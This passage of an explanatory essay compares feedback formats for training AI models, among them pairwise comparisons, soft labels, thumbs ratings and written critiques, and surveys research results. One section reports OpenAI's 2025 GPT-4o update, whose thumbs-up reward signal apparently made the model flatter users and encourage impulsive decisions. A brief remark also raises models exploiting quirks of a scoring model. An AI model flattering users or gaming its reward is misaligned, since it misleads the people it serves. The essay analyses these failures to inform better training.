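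The paper's experiments are weak evidence for a floor. On real preference data, three small models scored between 40% and 44% when trained on human feedback alone, and between 44% and 47% when an extra signal was added. If these scores are accuracies on pairs, as the paper says all its metrics are, every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

*NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) gives the clearest account of blindness, for labels that come from language models. It considers a task description with more than one reasonable reading. For example, a content moderator might ask a model to mark comments as toxic or safe without mentioning sarcasm. "That was a brilliant move, genius" is then toxic on one reading and safe on another. If the labels don't depend on which reading the moderator intends, any learner's worst-case error is at least half the share of comments on which the readings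 differ. If 20% of comments are sarcastic, that minimum is 10% however many labels the learner sees, because it can do no better than guess at random on the sarcastic ones.

The model assumes that the labels carry no information about which reading is intended, and Anahtarci notes that a more informative channel can resolve the ambiguity. Here, adding a sentence about sarcasm would resolve it. In a test with a small language model, one prompt gave a positive floor and a paraphrase of it gave a floor of zero. In another check, the readings the researcher had written down did not meet the condition for applying the floor. The result therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, and doesn't establish that human labels have such a floor.

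### Errors that people share

Between independent mistakes and complete blindness lies shared bias, where answers are informative but all lean the same way. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, give this case a formula. A learner acts K times, and after each attempt M sources compare its behaviour with a reference. Each source's probabilities may differ from those of an ideal judge by a total of at most ω over all K attempts. The researchers prove that the learner's total loss need not grow faster than about

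√(K/M) + ω

and that no learner can do better than the larger of the two terms in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

With 10,000 attempts and one source, the first term is 100. With 100 sources it is 10, and with 10,000 sources it is 1. If ω is 50, it stays at 50 however many sources there are, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first hundred. Treating all answers as unbiased can also make the bias worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that does this loses about ω × √K, which is 5,000 with these numbers.

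### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons depend only on differences in value, so, as Shi and colleagues note, they identify a reward function only up to an added constant. Adding ten to the value of two summaries doesn't change which one a person prefers. The learner can pick the better summary without knowing the constant, but it needs the constant to decide whether either summary is good enough to publish. In RLHF, people usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant. A reward model can therefore learn which of two answers to a hard question is better without learning that both are useless. More comparisons don't provide the missing reference point, but asking "Would you publish this as it is?" does.

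Choices also don't determine the scale of the values, because they depend only on the gap in value multiplied by β. The scale doesn't affect which output is best, but it matters when a developer weighs the reward against something else, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model, or adds one person's values to another's.

People who never make mistakes reveal only the order of their preferences, which leaves even more undetermined. They would make the same choices among three summaries whether they valued them at 1, 2 and 3 or at 1, 2 and 100. Suppose one system always writes the middle summary and another writes the best or the worst with equal probability. The two systems are equally good on average under the first set of values, but the unpredictable one is far better under the second.

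In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and others examine such ambiguities for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons. For each kind, they ask which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same, and whether those changes affect the task the learner needs the reward for. An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. This test is more useful than asking whether a format identifies the reward exactly, because hardly any format does.

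### Disagreement hidden in pooled choices

When many people answer, the unknown scale can make comparisons favor the option with less total value. Suppose 60 of 100 readers don't drive and prefer summary A of the bridge article by 1 point because it is shorter. The other 40 drive across the bridge and prefer B by 4 points because it mentions the toll. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of the comparisons no matter how many are collected, even though B is ahead in total value by 160 points to 60.

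Mistakes can reverse the result, because people with a mild preference pick the wrong option more often and so have less influence on the total.

| β | How often non-drivers choose A | Share of all choices for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 42% |
| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 1.6 | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 60% |

The majority therefore favours the wrong summary only if the non-drivers choose fairly reliably. More careful annotators would make this particular problem worse.

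At β = 3, A wins 57% of the time. A would win just as often if all 100 readers agreed and valued A about 0.1 points more than B. Pooled single answers therefore can't distinguish that group from the divided one, even though A is the right choice by 10 points in total when the readers agree and B is the right choice by 100 when they are divided.

Asking each reader twice would distinguish a slight preference shared by everyone from a divided group. With a shared preference, a reader's two answers agree 51% of the time, provided she doesn't just remember the first. In the divided group, they agree 95% of the time. The buttons stay the same, and the only change is that the data show which answers come from the same person. It would still be impractical to learn how strong the drivers' preference is, since at β = 3 a driver picks A about six times in a million.

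In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use the term hidden context for whatever affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered or which criterion they used. They show that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, which scores each option by the share of its comparisons that it wins, averaged over the options it could meet. Their alternative trains the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each response, where a wide spread indicates that people may disagree. In the toll example, a wide spread and a tiny gap fit the pooled answers equally well, so the method has to rely on patterns across many responses and on its assumptions about their shape.

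### How much value pooled comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage with a ratio from voting theory called distortion. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what the method chooses, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the toll example, if readers value the summary they like less at zero, choosing A gives a ratio of 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7.

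They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everybody follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same β. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The proof constructs a group of users whose disagreement doesn't show up in the data. To use round numbers, suppose β = 5 and there are a hundred possible responses. One fifth of the users value a special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special response then wins 50% of its comparisons, and so does every other response. The learner therefore cannot identify the special response from the comparisons, although its average value is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08. Whatever the learner chooses, it will almost certainly lose 60% of the achievable value.

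Gölz and colleagues also bound the distortion of RLHF when training may change the model freely. Their guarantee is the square of the expression above.

| β | How often a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

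The loss is small for people who make many mistakes and grows as people become more reliable. For large β, RLHF's true worst case lies somewhere between β and roughly β²/4.

In practice, developers also keep the model close to its original behaviour. Under this constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, because the reward model fits the pairs that people saw often at the expense of rare ones, and the constrained model may have to choose between the responses in a rare pair. If the system's choices of the two responses in a pair are correlated, no value of β limits the distortion. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. So part of the loss comes from how the learner uses the comparisons, and collecting more would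 not fix it.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real groups of users resemble them. The absolute limit applies to every method only when each person answers once. When people give several answers each, it still holds for methods, including RLHF, that rarely choose an option that loses to every other option. But Gölz and colleagues note that a more elaborate method could use the connections between one user's answers to find the special response. If a single known user answered each comparison many times, the learner could recover that person's values up to a constant.

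Another remedy is to ask a different question. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Debmalya Mandal, Ariel Procaccia, Nisarg Shah and David Woodruff let the designer choose both what voters report and how to combine the reports. They then studied how many bits each voter must provide for a given distortion. In 2020, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff settled the relationship, apart from logarithmic factors. With m options and a target distortion d, each voter must provide about

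- m/d bits if the voting rule is deterministic
- m/d³ bits if it may use chance

Halving the distortion therefore takes about twice as many bits per voter in the first case and eight times as many in the second. Adding voters doesn't make up for using fewer bits per voter, because the bound applies to the worst possible group of any size.

The type of information matters as well as the amount. A full ranking of 100 options can nominally carry 525 bits, yet a deterministic rule that sees only rankings can't guarantee a distortion better than the order of m², or 10,000. By the first formula, a well-designed question about strength of preference could reduce this to the order of 100 with a few bits per voter, again ignoring logarithmic factors. These results assume that each voter's values add up to 1 and that voters answer without error, which makes them more pessimistic than those of Gölz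 and colleagues.

### Hard labels and soft labels

The case for narrow answers is strongest when a richer format is slow to use and more examples are easy to get. Image classification is a well-studied example. A hard label names one class, such as "dog". A soft label spreads probability over several, such as 70% dog, 20% wolf and 10% coyote.

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2023), in *On the informativeness of supervision signals*, compared the two by counting how many facts of the form "x is closer to y than to z" a learner can extract from the labels. With n images and k classes, the counts are

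- hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)
- soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2

For 1,000 images and ten classes, this gives about 0.9 million facts from hard labels and 5 million from soft ones. Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label over ten classes costs ten times as much as a hard one, because the annotator has to consider every class. So soft labels provide 5.5 times as many facts for ten times the cost. A developer with plenty of images can get more for the same money by buying hard labels for more of them, but one with few images has to get as much as possible from each. The rule of thumb in the paper's supplement is to use softer labels with little data and harder labels with a lot.

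Their cost calculations give a more mixed result than that rule. Hard labels became preferable as the number of images and classes increased if cost was weighted heavily, but soft labels remained preferable if performance was given more weight. The preference for hard labels with a lot of data comes from theory, simulations and the assumed cost. In their experiments with labels from people, moderately soft labels generally produced better classifiers than hard ones, and the advantage grew when the test images differed more from the training images.

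The small-data experiment used either 80 or 8 labelled images per class. Its score is the cross-entropy, which is lower when the classifier assigns more probability to the correct labels. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would score 2.30.

| Labels | 80 images per class | 8 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Soft, averaged from about 50 hard labels per image | 1.67 | 2.15 |
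| Soft, from ten sliders per image | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Hard, with 20% of the probability spread evenly over other classes | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| Soft, from ratings of how typical the image is | 2.10 | 2.25 |

Soft labels mostly did better, but the researchers got most of the improvement in the fourth row by making hard labels less certain, with no extra information from people. Some of the benefit of soft labels in this experiment must therefore come from preventing overconfidence and not from what annotators know about wolves and coyotes. The typicality ratings, which took about 35 judgements per image, did worse than plain hard labels.

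The second row also weakens the contrast between rich and narrow feedback. Each of those soft labels averages about 50 people's single choices. Many narrow answers about one image add up to a rich description of how people see it, without anyone having to state a probability.

People don't need to describe every class either. In a further test, labels that gave probabilities for two, three or four classes led to better scores than labels for all ten. The theoretical paper *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) concludes that an annotator who has already picked one class can improve the label by describing only the others. For example, someone who picked "dog" could add that the animal looks more like a wolf than a cat.

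### From stars to thumbs

On websites, where users can decline to answer, a narrow format may also attract more answers. In 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up and down. *Variety* reported that year that Netflix had tested thumbs with hundreds of thousands of members and received three times as many ratings.

In the MovieLens estimates from an earlier section, two thumbs ratings of the same film shared 0.42 bits, and two ratings on the finer scales shared about 0.82. By this rough measure, three thumbs ratings would provide about 1.27 bits, compared with 0.82 for one star rating, and thumbs would provide more information in total once people gave 1.9 times as many ratings. This assumes that Netflix's users resemble those of MovieLens and that the additional ratings are as informative as the old ones. The new ratings might be less informative because they come from less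 attentive people, or more useful because they cover people and films that previously had none.

YouTube had a different reason to switch. Its 2009 blog post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that nearly all ratings were five stars, with one star a distant second and hardly any in between. Suppose 90% of ratings are five stars, 6% are one star, and the other three levels share the rest equally. The entropy of a rating is then 0.63 bits, far below the 2.32 bits it would have if all five levels were equally likely. If four and five stars become a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down, 0.43 bits remain. A 50% increase in the number of ratings would make up for that loss.

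In 2022 Netflix made its ratings somewhat more detailed again by adding a "two thumbs up" button, so that people could separate films they loved from films they merely liked. Collecting more single thumbs from a viewer would have been a slow way to learn this difference, and would not have helped at all for a film she rated only once.

### Thumbs and the sycophantic GPT-4o

Having many answers is more dangerous when they share a bias and a system optimises for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

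In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that this had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

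A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was right. If users give more thumbs-ups to flattering answers, collecting ten times as many ratings will only measure that tendency more precisely. In the terms of Shi and colleagues, more sources reduce the noise but leave ω unchanged. Correcting the bias would require an independent check on whether the answers were right.

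OpenAI blamed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only in part. It described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

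OpenAI faced a similar choice between many narrow answers and a few richer ones when it decided whether to release the update. Numerical results from tests with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new model, but some expert testers had said its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' results and later called this the wrong decision.

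## Whether learners retain the extra information of rich feedback

The expert testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off gave OpenAI information missing from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but their remarks did not change the model. A critique is worth writing only if it improves the system's behaviour. That depends on how training uses the critique, and the most common training methods cannot use words directly.

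### How training loses a critique

Standard RLHF needs a number for each output, so a developer might turn the comment "the date is wrong" on a bridge summary into two stars out of five. The score applies to the whole summary, so training makes all of it less likely, including the correct sentences.

With enough scored summaries, the reward model can still learn that wrong dates lower the score, but the language model then has to discover this by trial and error. If all its attempts have the wrong date, they may all get the same score, and then it learns nothing from them.

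A developer can also show the model the comment and ask for a revised summary, which will probably say 2021. This doesn't change the model, so the next reader may get a wrong date again. Training on many such exchanges may only make the model better at revising, but users normally want a good answer on the first attempt, before anybody has written a critique.

### Comments and marked errors from people

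In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Jérémy Scheurer and others (2022) found a simple way to carry the improvement over to the first attempt.

1. The model summarises a text, and a person comments on the summary.
2. The model reads the comment and writes several revised summaries. A program picks the one that fits the comment best.
3. The developers train the model to produce this revised summary from the original text alone, without the comment.

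With only 100 comments, a version of GPT-3 learned to summarise roughly as well as people. In a separate synthetic test, only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, reliably made the changes requested in the feedback, though much smaller models can do this today.

In a larger 2023 study, the group found that results kept improving with more comments, and that training on the revised summaries worked better than training on summaries written by people. Combining comments with comparisons worked better than using either alone. This suggests that the two formats convey partly different information, although the combination also takes more of people's time. If a comment takes three times as long as a comparison, as estimated earlier, 100 comments should be tested against 300 comparisons.

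Zeqiu Wu and others (2023) came closer to equal cost in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Workers read long answers to questions and marked passages that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that contained false or unverifiable claims. They could also report missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, and each model scored the answer piece by piece where possible. The feedback was still reduced to numbers, but these recorded the kind of error and often its location. If the third of five sentences contains a false claim, the reward model for facts should give −1 to that sentence and +1 to the others. Training can then discourage the third sentence without discouraging the rest.

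Workers from the same group also compared four answers to each question, which gave six pairs. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question. Human evaluators found fewer errors in answers from the model trained on marked errors than in those from the model trained on comparisons. This is good evidence that a learner can retain information about where an error is and what kind it is. It doesn't separate the effect of the format from that of the learner, because one model had three reward models scoring parts of its answers and the other had a single score for the whole answer. The evaluators also looked for the same kinds of errors that the workers had marked, which favours the model trained on marked errors.

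### Moving a revision to the first attempt

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two newer methods in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, as the learner. It attempted a task, received a written critique, and tried again with the critique in view. It got a reward for each attempt, but the final test counted only first attempts, made without critiques. All the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, not from people.

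In the method called self-distillation, the model learns from its own revised answers. Write x₀ for the original task, y₁ for the revised answer, R(y₁) for its reward and π(y₁ | x₀) for the probability that the model gives this answer without seeing the critique. Each revised answer changes the model in the direction

(R(y₁) − b) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

The second factor is the change that would make the revised answer more likely at the first attempt, and the first factor sets the size and sign of that change. The baseline b is usually the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, so training makes better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

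The obvious baseline is the average reward of the revised answers, but it causes a problem. If the critiques are good, all the revised answers in a group may be correct. Each reward then equals the average, R(y₁) − b is zero, and the model doesn't change, even if all its first attempts were wrong. With N revised answers per task, each correct with probability p, this happens (or they are all wrong, with the same effect) with probability

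pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

For groups of eight, this gives the following.

| Share of revised answers that are correct | Groups from which the model learns nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

So the better the critiques are, the less the model learns from them. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts were correct and all eight revisions are, every revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The weight falls to zero only once all the first attempts are correct too.

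The model writes its revised answers after reading the critique, so they differ from what it would typically write without one. An exact correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the answer's probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each word, so it quickly becomes extreme. If each of 200 words is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is about 0.00004. Training was unstable with the exact correction and with versions that limited the ratios. Using no correction worked better, although it introduces a bias. Imitating only the correct revisions, which is how Song and colleagues describe the method of Scheurer and others, also did worse than using no correction, because the model learns nothing from failed revisions.

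The other method trains the model to predict the critique from the task and its own answer, in addition to the usual training on rewards. It is less obvious why this helps, because predicting "you forgot that the path can't cross a wall" is a different skill from finding a path. The paper's explanation is that rewards are rare on hard tasks, but every failed attempt still gets a critique, and to predict it, the model has to represent what went wrong. On one of the puzzles, Binary Matrix, the model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts before training. The paper proves a version of its explanation only for a simplified model in the early stage of training.

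The table shows scores for first attempts after training. The scores are shares of correct answers, except in the last two rows, where a model judge scored stories and other texts from 1 to 10. In the column "Rewards, with critiques shown", the model revised its answers after critiques during training but learned only from rewards.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards, with critiques shown | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
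|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
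| AIME 2024, trained on DeepMath | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, letting the model see critiques made no real difference to its first attempts, while both new methods more than doubled the score. On Binary Matrix, however, the model reached 0.950 just from practising with critiques in view, so most of the improvement carried over without a special method. This is probably because the critiques helped it reach its first correct answers, after which ordinary rewards were enough.

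The gains are much smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differ more from the training problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so an increase from 0.058 to 0.088 means about one more problem solved. The gains are also modest on WritingBench, which includes kinds of writing the model had not trained on.

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a statement of whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation did clearly worse on both tasks, so the critiques contained useful information beyond the verdict. But the critic was a far more capable model than the learner, and its comments could contain steps of the solution that were new to the learner. A person's comment on a summary instead conveys what that person wants, and it may be vague or mistaken. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to need filtering.

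A model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise its own answers after training. When the researchers had it do so for up to five rounds, its answers improved, mostly in the first few rounds.

### Six formats in ten simulated environments

Puzzles have known answers, so one bit is enough to record whether an attempt succeeded, but in control tasks such as walking, behaviour can be better or worse in many ways. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six feedback formats in ten control environments. In six of the environments a simulated body learns to run, swim or walk, one has a robot arm, and three have cars in traffic. A program that knew the true reward supplied 10,000 pieces of feedback in each format. Clips of behaviour were at most 50 steps long.

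| Format | What the program supplied | How the reward model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Predicted the score |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Ranked it above the other |
| Demonstration | A clip by an expert system | Ranked it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's version of a learner's clip | Ranked it above the learner's clip |
| Description | The average reward of a group of similar moments | Predicted the average |
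| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | Ranked it above the other |

The last column shows how much the learner's method matters. The method turns demonstrations and corrections into comparisons in which the expert's clip is always preferred, so the label carries no information. The learner can gain information only from the expert's clip, and the reward model still has to infer which of the clip's 50 steps made it better.

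Without noise, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best behaviour, although demonstrations were best for the swimmer. In three environments, some formats led to behaviour as good as the expert's. For the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", every format did much worse than training on the true reward. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments.

This shows what a learner can retain from a format when the feedback is perfect, but it doesn't help much in choosing a format for people to use. Nobody could state the average reward of thousands of groups of body positions. A demonstration also takes a person much longer than a comparison, but each counted as one piece of feedback in the experiment. Descriptions concern single moments, while ratings and comparisons concern whole clips, so the advantage of descriptions could come from showing where the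 reward was, as with the marked sentences in the study by Wu and others.

The researchers then added noise and measured how closely each learned reward followed the true one. Accuracy fell most for ratings and comparisons. It fell less for descriptions, and noise badly hurt training with them only for the swimmer. Rewards learned from demonstrations started out less accurate but changed little. Moderate noise sometimes improved the behaviour learned from corrections, possibly because noise mostly affects pairs of similar quality, so the learner relies more on pairs that clearly differ. These rankings depend on how the researchers translated one noise level into six formats. For demonstrations, they shifted the recorded movements slightly instead of simulating a clumsy demonstrator, whose mistakes would build up over a clip.

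With fewer pieces of feedback, comparisons did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions became noticeably worse. The researchers drew the smaller sets from the full ones without recalculating the rating levels or the groups, which may have disadvantaged ratings and descriptions.

A more accurate reward did not reliably produce better behaviour. Some learned rewards for the simulated humanoid had little correlation with the true reward but still led to nearly expert behaviour, while the ant behaved poorly even though the correlation was high. Evaluating only the reward model can therefore rank the feedback formats wrongly.

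### When finer labels produce a worse model

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, expected detailed feedback on images to help, especially when there were few examples, but found the opposite. They used about 5,000 images that two AI systems had made from written prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would work as a phone background, a T-shirt print or a presentation slide, and the average of these ratings was the coarse label.

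Each image had up to twelve fine-grained scores. Eight covered its quality, including whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny. The other four measured how well it matched the objects, properties, actions and relations in the prompt. One reward model learned to predict people's overall rating directly from the image and the prompt. The fine-grained models predicted the detailed scores first, then used a sum of those scores, with learned weights, to predict the same overall rating.

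The direct model predicted people's ratings better. It was also much cheaper if every label costs the same, since an image with all twelve detailed scores then costs at least twelve times as much to label as one with only an overall rating. Using prompt-matching scores as well as image-quality scores improved the predictions made from detailed scores, but the direct model's predictions were still better.

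The design of the learner explains part of this. The fine-grained models had the same overall ratings as the direct model, plus the detailed scores, but they had to pass everything through those scores. If people like an image for its composition and composition isn't on the list, the second step can't recover that preference, by the data processing inequality. A weighted sum also can't represent that a funny image is good on a T-shirt but bad on a slide, and averaging over uses had already removed that distinction from the target.

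The detailed scores also came from AI models, while the overall ratings came from people. If the models score "captivating" differently than people would, their scores add noise. The result is therefore weak evidence against asking people for details. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues built an artificial overall score from known attributes, and the detailed feedback did help. So details can help when the list includes the attributes that matter and the scores are accurate, but a designer often can't be sure of either in advance.

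The final measure also favoured the coarse format, because it was based on how well each model predicted further overall ratings. A model with separate scores for distortion and photorealism might still be more useful to someone who wants to change only one of those qualities.

### Is a written comment worth 17,600 bits?

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, explain the advantage of text by its bandwidth. A score from 1 to 10 can carry at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A text of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most

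1,024 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17,600 bits

which is over 5,000 times as much. Both figures are nominal capacities. The calculation gives the same result for a careful critique, a recipe for soup and a random string of tokens. Ye and colleagues say themselves, in a footnote, that the figure doesn't measure useful supervision or mutual information, and that the usable amount can be much smaller.

In their method, a language model acts as a coach. It reads the learner's response and a list of criteria for a good one, then writes general advice for similar tasks. After a dull chapter for a travel guide to Morocco, for example, the coach advises using concrete sensory details. A copy of the model reads this advice and serves as the teacher. At each word of the learner's response, training moves the learner's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's, even though the learner doesn't see the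 advice. So the learner receives guidance on every word instead of one score for the whole response.

Training on advice mostly did better than training on scores. When Qwen3-8B learned from an earlier copy of itself, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, rose from 34.5% to 40.0%, compared with 37.3% for training on scores. With GPT-4o as the coach, training on scores did slightly better on that test (38.2% against 37.4%), but training on advice did better on the other four. Training on advice also improved results less than training on scores did on the training requests, but more on new ones, so the trained model may be less prone to exploiting quirks of the scoring model.

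Bandwidth is a poor explanation for the result with Qwen3-8B as its own coach. The coach had no information that the learner lacked at the start, except the criteria GPT-4o had written, which the scoring model also used. The advice therefore added no additional knowledge of what people want, so it must have helped the learner make better use of what was already available.

Another experiment with smaller models varied what the teacher read. The first column of numbers gives response quality out of 100, and the second gives accuracy on a separate instruction-following test.

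| What training used | Quality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| A score from 1 to 10, as a reward | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| One of ten fixed instructions, such as "Improve factual accuracy" | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The criteria, with no comment on the response | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| The full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| General advice based on the critique | 68.6 | 68.8 |

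Quality rose by 2.9 points with the score and 1.5 with the menu of ten instructions, although the two have the same nominal capacity. The full critique had room for thousands of bits but did hardly better than the score. It also made the model worse at following instructions, apparently because a teacher that has just read a critique starts to write like a critic, and the learner copies this. The criteria alone raised quality by 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the best method, although they contain no feedback on the response. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

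*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the content of a text matters. The researchers trained a system to recommend products from people's purchase histories. After each suggestion, a simulated customer wrote a rating and a short review, and the system used these to suggest something else. Reviews that matched the customer's tastes improved the recommendations. "I like it" or "I do not like it" worked about as well as no feedback. When the researchers swapped in another customer's review of the same product, the system did worse than with no feedback. The swapped reviews had the same nominal capacity as the right ones but described the wrong person's preferences.

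A weaker version of the bandwidth argument is sound. If a scoring model gives the top score to several responses, training on that score can't favour the best of them. Ye and colleagues show this with 200 options of varying quality and five reward levels. The learner treats all options on the same level alike, whereas one given the full target reproduces its shape. They don't claim that this limits every method based on scores. Averaging many noisy ratings, like repeating comparisons, can reveal differences too small for the scale to record in a single rating.

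### A fair test

To find out whether rich feedback is worth the effort, researchers would have to keep the people, the time they spend, the learner and the final measure the same across formats. The study by Wu and others came closest, with workers from the same group and about six minutes per question in both formats. Most of the other experiments used models or programs in place of people, so they had no human time to compare.

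Researchers could randomly assign people to write critiques, mark errors or compare outputs, and give each group the same total time, including reading time. The test should cover several time limits, because a format that works better over an afternoon may not work better over a year.

Keeping the learner the same is harder, because a method that trains on text can't train on a bare choice. Researchers could train a copy of the same model on each group's feedback, with equal computation and equal effort spent tuning each method. To isolate what the learner retains, they could also train two copies on the same critiques, one on the full text and the other only on the verdict each critique implies. Since both copies learn from the same people's work over the same amount of time, any difference between them comes from the words. A third copy could be trained on critiques of other outputs, to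 check that the learner is using what people said about the output in question and not just seeing more text about good writing.

The final measure should be the quality of first attempts at new tasks, judged by people who gave none of the feedback. They should judge in a format that no group used, because models tend to score better in the format they were trained on. For the bridge summaries, researchers could ask new readers whether they would publish each summary as it stands, and separately check its facts against the article.
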